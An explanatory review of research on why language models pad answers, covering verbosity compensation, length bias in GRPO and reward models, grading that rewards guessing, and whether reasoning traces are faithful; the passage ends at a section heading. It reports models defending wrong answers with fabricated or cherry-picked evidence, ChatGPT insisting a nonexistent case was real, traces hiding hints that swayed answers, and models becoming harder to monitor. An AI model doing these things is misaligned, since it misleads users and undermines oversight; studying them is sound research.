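Zhang and colleagues define verbosity compensation as giving a reply that could be shorter without losing information, despite an instruction to be concise. They used only questions whose reference answers have at most three tokens and counted any longer reply as verbose, which made verbosity easy to detect. They gave 14 models up to 500 questions from each of five datasets. Four contain questions about long documents, and the fifth is a version of MMLU in which the model must write an answer instead of choosing a letter.

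They then read verbose replies that were not fully correct and sorted them into five types:

| Type | Question | Reference answer | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguity** | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large |
| **Repeating the question** | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
| **Enumerating** | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
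| **Verbose detail** | Which American football player holds the record for the 40-yard sprint? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |
| **Verbose format** | What types of activities occur in a certain place? | alleged phenomena | "Disappearances folklore", with the quotation marks |

The mix depends on the model and the questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly repeated the question on MMLU (68% of classified replies), but on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, it most often listed several answers (48%).

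Every model was sometimes verbose. Llama-3-70B had the lowest average rate, 13.62%. The 50.40% rate that the paper's abstract gives for GPT-4 is GPT-4o's rate on one dataset, NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts. GPT-4o's average over all five datasets was 29.39%. The highest average in the paper, 74.19% for Mistral 7B, appears to be a mistake, since the five rates listed for that model average 53.6%.

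Verbose replies were also less accurate. The researchers scored each reply by recall, the share of the words in the reference answer that appear in the reply. If $C$ is the set of concise replies and $V$ the set of verbose ones, the gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\frac{|r_i\cap y_i|}{|y_i|} - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\frac{|r_i\cap y_i|}{|y_i|},$$

where $r_i$ is the reply and $y_i$ the reference answer. A positive gap means that concise replies did better. Recall doesn't penalise extra words, and it may even favour verbose replies, which have more chances to include the right one.

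The largest gap in average recall between concise and verbose replies was 27.61 points, for Llama-3-70B on Qasper (55.8% against 28.2%). Only about 14% of its Qasper replies were verbose, so the lower figure comes from roughly 70 replies. Across all models and datasets, the gap averaged 12.07 points, and concise replies did better in 63 of the 70 combinations. Verbose replies did better in the other seven, by as much as 9.43 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash on NarrativeQA.

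The choice of questions probably accounts for part of the gap. Every reference answer is very short, so a correct reply without padding is nearly always short too, while a wrong reply can be any length. If a model answers with the wrong person, and that person has four names, the reply counts as verbose even though it contains no padding.

The published version, *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2025), replaces the token count with a judgement by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which matched the researchers' own labels on 93 of 100 replies. The average gap on Qasper fell from 20.34 to 13.48 points, and Llama-3-70B's gap there fell to about 24. The pattern still appears under this better test, but it is weaker. The new test may have its own bias, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is given the reference answer and could be more likely to label a wrong reply redundant.

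### Measuring the uncertainty behind the padding

A gap in accuracy doesn't yet show that the model was unsure. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped replies by length and measured the uncertainty of each group. For three open models they used perplexity,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token of its reply. A perplexity of 2 means that the tokens were, on average, as uncertain as a coin toss. For one closed model they compared several replies to the same question by linking similar replies in a graph. A score calculated from the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes its links, is higher when the replies fall into more separate groups.

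Uncertainty rose with length in all four models, sharply at around three tokens. But perplexity is an awkward measure of uncertainty here. There are more ways to word a sentence than to write a number, so a padded reply can have high perplexity even when the model is sure of the answer inside it. Comparing several replies partly avoids this problem, but the researchers report that measure for only one model.

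These experiments are the main evidence that uncertainty lengthens the text users see, but the replies they tested should have been only one to three tokens long, far shorter than a full explanation. In a smaller test that comes somewhat closer to one, the researchers asked two models to reason in steps of fewer than ten tokens. Replies that broke the limit had recall 11 to 25 points lower than those that kept to it.

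### Padding in newer models

All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the gap, relative to each model's average recall, shrinks as models improve. The correlation between this relative gap and a model's ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbots, ranged from −0.34 to 0.09 across the datasets. With only 14 models, correlations that weak can't show whether the relative gap shrinks.

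In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a very short response, and counted the characters beyond a minimal sufficient answer. When asked which planet is the largest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all added the planet's diameter and other facts to the minimal answer, "Jupiter". The least wordy model overall was the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, which averaged 23 excess characters, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2.

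The factual questions are so easy that the researchers didn't check whether the answers were right. The models padded answers they could hardly have been uncertain about, so a reader can't conclude from extra facts about Jupiter that a model was guessing. The researchers also didn't ask for brief answers, so this padding isn't verbosity compensation in the strict sense.

To find out whether doubt adds to this habit, researchers need to compare answers from the same model. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) does this for models that accept images and can answer with or without a reasoning trace. For a given model and mode, wrong responses were generally longer than right ones. They also had more writing faults that users could see, even among responses of similar length. This is the closest recent evidence to the original finding, though it links length to error and not to the model's uncertainty.

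Comparing different models can give the opposite impression. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote longer legal answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, probably because the more capable models in the test also write more. But GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with answers of about 990 words, against 2,320 for the wordiest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experts' reference answers averaged 536 words.

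### Forks in a reasoning trace

In a reasoning trace, flat distributions can keep occurring long after the first word, and forking tokens such as "maybe" and "wait" tend to appear at those points. "Maybe the question means the mainland only" opens a line of thought that takes several sentences to work through, and those sentences can contain further forks.

Devic and colleagues took the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy in each dataset and counted how often they appeared in each trace. They compared this count with trace length using Spearman's correlation, which compares only how the two quantities rank the traces. In both reasoning models they examined, the median correlation across ten datasets was well above 0.8. It was much lower in the Qwen2.5 model before reasoning training.

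Some of that correlation is arithmetic, as it is for hedge counts. More surprisingly, in OpenThinker2, counting the most useful single token predicted wrong answers almost as well as measuring the full length of the trace, with an average AUROC of 0.724 against 0.728. That token was "maybe" in seven of the ten datasets, "Alternatively" in two and "considering" in one.

The researchers picked the best token for each dataset after seeing the results, which slightly inflates the single-token score. Adding more high-entropy tokens to the count generally improved the score until it matched that of trace length, as one would expect if forks carry much of the signal in a long trace. This doesn't prove that forks make traces long, since a trace that is long for some other reason also has room for more forks.

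### Bad starts

Length, doubt and error could go together because doubt lengthens the text, because extra text causes mistakes, or because something earlier causes both.

Questions that can't be answered provide some evidence that doubt lengthens text. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, describes a 2025 study by Fan and colleagues of questions that lack a necessary premise. Reasoning models often identify the gap early in the trace but then repeatedly speculate about what the user meant. A long calculation can't explain the length of these traces, because there is nothing to calculate. The survey also reports that overlong reasoning often begins when a model's first guess conflicts with its later working.

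An early mistake in a model's reasoning can produce both a long trace and a wrong answer. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer each problem in a set of competition mathematics problems 128 times. Longer attempts were less accurate even among attempts at the same problem, a comparison that most studies of length can't make. When the researchers read the long attempts, they typically found an early error, such as a wrong method or too much analysis of the problem's assumptions.

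They tested this by keeping the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of each wrong attempt and letting the model continue from there. For most wrong attempts, continuing from even the first 20% was considerably less likely to succeed than starting fresh. The longer the model had followed the bad attempt, the worse its chances became.

The researchers used only failed attempts, so some drop was to be expected, but it comes so early that much of the extra text must come after the model has gone wrong. On this account, a long trace often shows the model trying and failing to recover from a mistake it made in the first few paragraphs.

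### Forcing a model to continue

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested whether extra text itself causes errors. Whenever a model tried to end its reasoning trace, the researchers replaced the end marker with the word "Wait" and let the model continue. They used three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smallest model normally wrote 385 tokens and got 82.2% right:

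| Average length of the trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 385 tokens (natural stopping point) | 82.2% |
| 1,100 tokens | 87.3% |
| 15,980 tokens | 70.3% |

Results improved with some extra reasoning but worsened with a great deal of it. The same pattern appeared in all three models and on two harder sets of problems.

Forced continuation also made the answers more varied. The researchers stopped the smallest model after each "Wait", sampled several answers and calculated their entropy. On GSM8K, the entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. Part of this rise probably comes from different wordings of the same answer. If the entropy is in natural logarithms, a model that is right 70% of the time would otherwise need over a thousand equally likely wrong answers per question to reach 2.79.

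Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall in accuracy with a toy model. The answers are points on a line, normally distributed around a typical answer with variance $\sigma_\pi^2$, and the reward is a bell curve around the target with variance $\sigma_r^2$. Let $d$ be the distance from the typical answer to the target, and let $s^2$ be the sum of the two variances. The expected reward is

$$\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}.$$

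This is highest when $s^2 = d^2$, so the best variance for the answers is $d^2-\sigma_r^2$, if that number is positive. If the typical answer is 3 units off target and $\sigma_r$ is 1, the best variance is 8. With less variance the answers rarely reach the target, and with more they scatter too widely. If the typical answer is less than 1 unit off, any variance does harm. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gain in accuracy is mostly an illusion, produced by more varied guesses rather than better reasoning.

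That conclusion is hard to reconcile with school mathematics, where each problem has one correct number and more varied guesses would rarely be right. A rise of five percentage points looks more like the model correcting some of its mistakes.

The experiment shows that continuing can cause errors, but it explains less about ordinary long traces than it might seem to. Accuracy was still above its starting level when the trace was nearly three times its natural length, and was lowest at about 40 times that length. The method also does more than lengthen the trace, because "Wait" is itself a forking token and reopens a question that the model was about to close. When the *U-Space* researchers instead filled a trace with 20,000 tokens of counting, the model's preferred answers did not change. Reconsidering an answer seems to cause the errors, and Zhou, Ling and colleagues, in *When More Thinking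 Hurts*, likewise associate extended reasoning with abandoning correct answers.

Developers can also ask for more reasoning through a model's settings. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested this on larger commercial models with factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort, but its accuracy barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. GPT-5 mini made more confident false statements, or hallucinations, when it reasoned more. For most of these models, extra reasoning neither supplied missing facts nor reduced accuracy much.

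### People and models on the same puzzles

People also spend longer on hard problems, but they can give up. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) compares how long people and six open-weight reasoning models worked on the same questions. The main test is H-ARC, 400 visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples and uses it to fill in a grid.

Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer traces from the models, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. Within the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

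In Wang's records of the grid, the quickest quarter of people's failed attempts had a median of 16 edits, and the slowest quarter had 79. So some people stopped early, while others worked hard and still failed. The failed model traces contained more hedges than successful ones of similar length, which fits the idea that the models continued without getting closer to a solution.

One way to describe the difference is to ask when another step is worth taking. If $V(s_t)$ is the expected value of stopping after $t$ steps and $\kappa$ is the cost of one more, then continuing makes sense as long as

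$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\mid s_t] > \kappa.$$

A person who sees no way forward has little to gain from continuing and may have other things to do. A model's stopping point depends on what its training rewarded, which may include continuing even when that does little for accuracy.

The contrast appeared again on INTUIT, a set of questions about everyday physical and social situations, although the difference between people's successful and failed attempts was not statistically significant. It did not appear on Cortes, a set of relational reasoning problems, where successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. That result is uncertain because each model made only five to eight mistakes on Cortes.

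The H-ARC result has limits too. The models with enough data got between 80% and 95% of the puzzles wrong. Each attempted a puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle, not between one model's good and bad attempts.

Other hard questions have produced the reverse pattern. On the Korean questions in *KAIO* (2025), GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens when right and 5,532 when wrong. Qwen3-32B also wrote more when it was right, and most of the other models showed no detectable difference. But on medical questions, *Medmarks* (2026) found that reasoning models of various sizes and from various companies typically wrote more when they were wrong. Neither study compares attempts at the same question, so the mix of questions may explain some of the disagreement.

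Wang proposes an experiment to separate persistence from its consequences. Researchers would give the same model randomly assigned token budgets on the same question, collect repeated answers at each budget, and measure how often they were right. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, long failed traces could be a side effect of a strategy that works on average. If accuracy levelled off while the traces kept growing, the extra text would do little to help the model find the answer.

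## How training rewards longer answers

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually train it further with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers, a scoring system scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If longer answers tend to score higher, the model learns to write more, even if nobody meant to reward length.

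### Preferences for longer replies

For chatbots, the scores often come from human preferences. People, or another language model, compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each reply a single number, to predict those choices. If two replies have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers the first is

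$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}.$$

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. The raters' choices don't include their reasons, so if raters pick the longer reply a little more often, a reward model can predict their choices better by scoring longer replies higher.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, the average reply grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers compared replies of similar length, grouped in bands of 20 tokens, from before and after training. Only about 2% of the gain on WebGPT came from anything other than length, compared with 27% for general conversation and 53% for technical questions.

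The 2% figure is not very reliable, because training lengthened the WebGPT replies so much that few replies from before and after training fell into the same length band. When the researchers kept the model closer to its starting point, the figure was 15%.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close a reply came to a target length. In 56% of WebGPT comparisons, simulated raters preferred the resulting replies to those of the original model, compared with 58% after training with the real reward model. But picking the longest of eight replies from the original model won only 48% of the time, although those replies were longer than the ones from length-only training. So the raters were responding to more than length, and training on length must have changed the content too.

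The human preferences favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models favoured them much more. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. Balancing the data by length brought the correlation down to −0.13, but the reward model then predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and barely better than chance, so it had apparently learned little besides length.

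Newer reward models don't all share this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where a correct solution can be made longer without becoming wrong. Each problem came with a correct solution of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184 and a padded correct one of about 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether or not it is padded. The oldest model did no better than chance at picking the unpadded correct solution over the wrong one, but it usually picked the padded correct one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a concise wrong solution above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

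Fein and colleagues reduced both kinds of bias without retraining. They took the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for padded and concise solutions, scaled it to a vector $p$ of length 1, and replaced each activation vector $h$ with $h-(p\cdot h)\,p$, which removes the part that points towards padding. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can push training towards others.

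Preference training can still double the length of a recent model's replies. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), it raised Qwen3-8B's average reply on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version of the training that accounts for length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so the model didn't need longer replies to improve.

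Reward models also penalise hedging. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge was on the correct answer, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on such rewards would discourage hedges that might stop a reader from trusting a long, uncertain answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites work in which preference training taught models to defend wrong answers with more convincing fabricated or cherry-picked evidence. People approved of the models' answers more often, but accuracy hardly improved.

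A general preference for length doesn't explain why wrong answers are longer than right ones, though. Explaining that requires a pressure that acts more strongly on wrong answers.

### Dividing the penalty by length

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm for training reasoning models, may supply such a pressure. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and a program typically gives each a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage measures how it did compared with the rest of its group:

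$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training then adjusts the model to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}\right],\quad\text{where}\quad S_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\big(q_{i,t}A_i,\ \tilde{q}_{i,t}A_i\big).$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $q_{i,t}$ is the current probability of its $t$-th token divided by the probability when the model wrote it. $\tilde{q}_{i,t}$ is the same ratio limited to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, which discourages large changes in a single update. At the start of an update both ratios are 1, so each token contributes $A_i/n_i$ before the division by $G$.

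Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that dividing by $n_i$ makes the penalty per token smaller for longer wrong answers. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, two right and two wrong. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. The table compares GRPO with Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the answer's length or the standard deviation. It can divide by a fixed number instead, here 2,500.

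| Answer | Length in tokens | GRPO, per token | Dr. GRPO, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 500 | +0.002 | +0.0002 |
| **Right** | 2,000 | +0.0005 | +0.0002 |
| **Wrong** | 500 | −0.002 | −0.0002 |
| **Wrong** | 2,000 | −0.0005 | −0.0002 |

Under GRPO, each token of the long wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty that each token of the short one gets, so training discourages long wrong answers less. Among right answers, training reinforces each token of the short one more strongly. Under Dr. GRPO, an answer's length doesn't affect how strongly training reinforces or penalises each token.

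While the model is writing, it has no label marking its answer as wrong. The bias can therefore lengthen wrong answers in particular only if failing attempts differ from successful ones in some way the model can detect, perhaps by containing more forking tokens. Training could then make the model more likely to keep writing whenever its text looks like a failing attempt.

Liu and colleagues also found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it. GRPO's formula may explain some of the steady growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers during training, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. When Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, its answers kept getting longer after its reward began to improve more slowly. Dr. GRPO limited this growth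 and made wrong answers to test questions considerably shorter, while maintaining accuracy.

Other experiments also link the growth to penalties for wrong answers. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Training only on negative advantages reproduced the early rise in length, but training only on positive ones did not. The rise depended on dividing by the standard deviation, a step Dr. GRPO also drops. Penalising wrong answers may increase length because the penalty also applies to the end marker, which makes the model less likely to stop there. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone.

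### How much of the gap comes from GRPO

Devic and colleagues tested the explanation by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. They then gave both versions about 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The lengths below are in characters:

| | GRPO, right | GRPO, wrong | Dr. GRPO, right | Dr. GRPO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean** | 795 | 2,846 | 1,003 | 1,314 |
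| **Median** | 631 | 836 | 921 | 1,093 |

Removing the two divisions from GRPO reduced the gap in mean length between wrong and correct answers from 2,051 characters to 311. So GRPO's bias probably widens the gap a great deal, but wrong answers are still longer without it.

The medians are much closer, with a gap of 205 characters under GRPO and 172 under Dr. GRPO. GRPO's large average gap must therefore come from a minority of extremely long wrong answers. For example, if 301 of the 341 wrong answers had 836 characters and the other 40 had 18,000, the average would be almost exactly what Devic and colleagues found.

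Those few answers have little effect on AUROC, which depends only on the order of the lengths. On TriviaQA, the AUROC for length was 0.538 before training, 0.643 after GRPO and 0.683 after Dr. GRPO, so length predicted errors slightly better after training without the bias. The averages over ten datasets were 0.558, 0.585 and 0.591. The improvement from training is small in either case, and this was one short training run on one model.

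Developers trained two of the 32B models in the earlier comparison, iw-SFT and OpenThinker2, only to imitate written reasoning traces, without GRPO, yet length predicted errors better in these two than in the other 32B models. They could still have inherited some of the bias, since OpenThinker's training traces came from DeepSeek-R1.

Wrong answers can also be longer than right ones early in training. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 school mathematics problems averaged 281 tokens early in GRPO training and 295 later, while right answers stayed at 212. GRPO had a larger effect in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), where it left a small Qwen3 model with wrong answers much longer than its right ones.

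Giving every token equal weight doesn't necessarily keep answers short. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports "length inertia" in training a trillion-parameter model. The training used such a token-level formula at first, and answers grew longer even on simple questions that the model got right on its first attempt. Doubling the maximum answer length from about 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but barely improved the reward.

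*Ring-Zero* attributes the extra length to the formula, which gives long answers more total credit. That can't be the whole explanation, because long wrong answers also get a larger total penalty. If the training used advantages like GRPO's, a question that the model always gets right wouldn't affect length, since every advantage would be zero. The extra length on easy questions would then have to carry over from training on harder ones. Either way, the result shows that training can lengthen answers the model is sure of.

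### No credit for "I don't know"

An unsure model could say so in a few words, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that such grading rewards guessing. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds experiments.

If a model's chance of being right is $p$, a guess earns $p$ points on average and an admission of ignorance earns none, so guessing pays however small $p$ is. If a wrong answer instead costs $L$ points, a guess earns $p-(1-p)L$ on average, and it pays only when

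$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

Of the ten influential benchmarks reviewed in the *Nature* article, only WildBench gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses language models to grade replies to real chat messages on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply containing factual errors earns 5 or 6.

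Grading by accuracy alone can hide how often a model is wrong, as results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, show. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and didn't answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many mistakes. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-5 mini would score about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 mini always to give its best guess, it got 76.7% wrong, so how often it abstained depended heavily on the prompt.

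Benchmark scores influence training indirectly, because developers use them to choose data and methods. Reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 and 0 also creates the same incentive. In the GRPO example above, a reply of "I don't know" would have an advantage of −1, just like a wrong answer. If the reply were five tokens long, the penalty would be 0.2 per token, 400 times the per-token penalty on the 2,000-token wrong answer. The difference would be smaller for a reasoning model, because its trace also counts towards the length.

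Right-or-wrong grading encourages a model to answer, but it doesn't by itself reward a long defence. "Russia" alone would get the same mark as "Russia" with four paragraphs about time zones. Length can help when a language model does the grading, because these judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, according to the *Nature* article.

### More doubt, but not more accuracy

Reasoning training also makes models express doubt much more often. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, collected 15,282 responses from 15 small open models, some trained to reason and some not. They had GPT-4o label each response for behaviours such as planning, correcting mistakes and expressing doubt. The table gives the share of responses that expressed doubt:

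| Benchmark | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| **LogiQA2** (logic) | 25.0% | 3.9% |
| **MATH-500** | 43.5% | 8.1% |
| **MMLU-Pro** | 52.8% | 10.2% |
| **VisualPuzzles** | 85.1% | 27.5% |
| **MathVista** (mathematics with images) | 51.6% | 7.2% |
| **MMMU** (academic questions with images) | 68.9% | 10.6% |

The reasoning models expressed doubt three to seven times as often. Their longer responses explain only part of the difference. When the researchers sorted the text-only responses into five groups by length, the reasoning models expressed doubt more often in every group except the shortest.

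To see whether doubt is a useful warning, Nyandwi and colleagues calculated

$$\text{Lift} = P(\text{correct}\mid\text{doubt}) - P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no doubt}).$$

On the text benchmarks, responses with doubt were right 51.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for those without it, a gap of 13.9 percentage points. With images, the gap was 16.1 points. A separate test of seven leading commercial and open models used only the text shown to users, and the gap there was 23.2 points.

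These figures mostly compare different questions, and hard questions could cause both doubt and mistakes. The researchers therefore had two versions of Qwen3-4B attempt each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times. In the reasoning version, attempts with and without doubt were about equally accurate on the same problem. In the other version, attempts with doubt were about 9 points less accurate. So for the reasoning version, doubt seems to indicate a hard question but doesn't help a user choose between two attempts at it.

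GPT-4o labelled responses as rationalisation when the reasoning seemed to work backwards from the answer. On the text benchmarks, 47.1% of these responses expressed doubt, compared with 15.3% of the others. This is only tentative evidence that rationalisation and doubt go together, because the researchers gave GPT-4o the correct answer along with each response. That may have made it more likely to label the reasoning as rationalisation when the response's answer was wrong.

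The same problem affects the study's most striking result. Responses whose expressed certainty matched the strength of their reasoning were right 99.6% of the time on the text benchmarks, and the others 20.0%. A judge that has the right answer could easily label a confident wrong response overconfident. The labels for doubt are less prone to this problem because they depend on visible phrases such as "I'm not sure".

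Even if expressing doubt doesn't improve accuracy, training may make it more common, because responses that expressed doubt often also contained corrections, which do improve accuracy. Among responses in which GPT-4o found a flaw, those with a correction were 39 percentage points more likely to reach the right answer. A reward for right answers would reinforce everything in a successful response, including any "maybe" that came before the correction.

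Reinforcement learning isn't the only possible source, though. Nyandwi and colleagues also tested two OLMo-3 models that had so far only been trained to imitate examples. The one learning to reason already expressed doubt in 33.1% of its responses, compared with 1.0% for the other.

The researchers also told a small reasoning model to express doubt at every step, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. The instruction may have disrupted the reasoning in other ways, so these drops don't show that doubt itself caused the mistakes.

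## Whether an explanation reports what produced the answer

Occasionally an explanation's text shows that its reasons didn't lead the model to the answer. In an example from *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025), a model was asked which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It described all four as symptoms, including bradycardia (a slow heartbeat), and then chose bradycardia, which was the right answer.

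An explanation is faithful if it names what led to the answer. Readers can't judge this from the explanation alone, because most explanations support the answer they come with. To find out, researchers have to change the question or the reasoning and see what happens to the answer.

### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that even "rationalisation" gives a model too much credit, because the word implies that the model can reflect on its reasons. When a user asks a chatbot to explain an answer, the model produces the explanation the same way it produced the answer, by predicting one token after another. A true account would draw on the training data, the parameters or the activations (the numbers computed inside the model as it runs). If the model can't consult these while it writes, its explanation can't be based on them. Sarkar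 calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they seem to explain.

One of Sarkar's examples is a New York lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had supplied was real. ChatGPT replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases, but it didn't exist. The lawyer had mistaken more output from ChatGPT for an independent check.

When a typical language model explains its answer, it reuses activations that it computed for the earlier text, including the question and the answer. Some information about how the answer arose may therefore be available to it. The explanation could still be inaccurate, so experiments are needed to test whether it is faithful.

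An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, as Sarkar accepts. If it contains a valid proof, readers can check it regardless of what produced the answer. The four paragraphs on Russian time zones contain no such proof, because they never count the time zones of other countries.

### When the text does some of the work

Sarkar's argument applies less well to reasoning traces, because the model can use them to produce the answer. If the answer depends partly on the trace, changing the trace should change the answer. The bad starts in *Re²* affected the answers that followed, but the counting in *U-Space* didn't, so the trace can't have mattered much on those very easy questions.

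*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) measures how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting off the reasoning after each sentence and asking for an answer at that point. If the answer stops changing early, the rest of the reasoning is probably post-hoc, meaning the model wrote it after it had reached its answer.

Post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. A person who answers "56" from memory when asked for 7 × 8 can truthfully say afterwards that they remembered it. Conversely, a reasoning trace that determines the answer can still omit something important, such as why the model never considered a particular option.

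Post-hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning may occur on different questions. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models with a strong initial belief mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, which is a common sign of post-hoc reasoning. Unfaithful reasoning was more likely when the initial belief was weak. If this holds generally, explanations are least faithful when confidence is low, which is also when infinite rationalisation would make them longest.

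Some developers give a model the answer and have it write reasoning that leads there. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), seeing the answer turns the reasoning into rationalisation, and trying to suppress the answer's influence makes the reasoning depend on it more. Having the model plan an abstract outline first works better. A chatbot asked to explain its answer is in a similar position, since it can already see that answer.

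The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, adds that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong students about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that take them about 6 minutes.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

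Researchers can also deliberately influence a model's answer and check whether its explanation mentions the influence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues worded prompts to bias a model's answers, and the model's explanations didn't reveal the bias.

In a typical version of the test, a model answers a question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint probably influenced the answer, and a faithful trace should mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers whose traces mention the hint.

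Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reported that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces acknowledged the hint in 39% of the answers that a hint had influenced. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8% for the same model. It suggests that the rates differ because its hints were more explicit, the language model that judged the traces used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and DeepSeek-R1 may have changed between the studies. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model. Even at the higher rate, the traces for about a quarter of the influenced answers didn't mention the hint.

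Reasoning training seems to help. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) finds that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. It hypothesises that rewards based on fixed rules encourage this.

### Justifying contradictory answers

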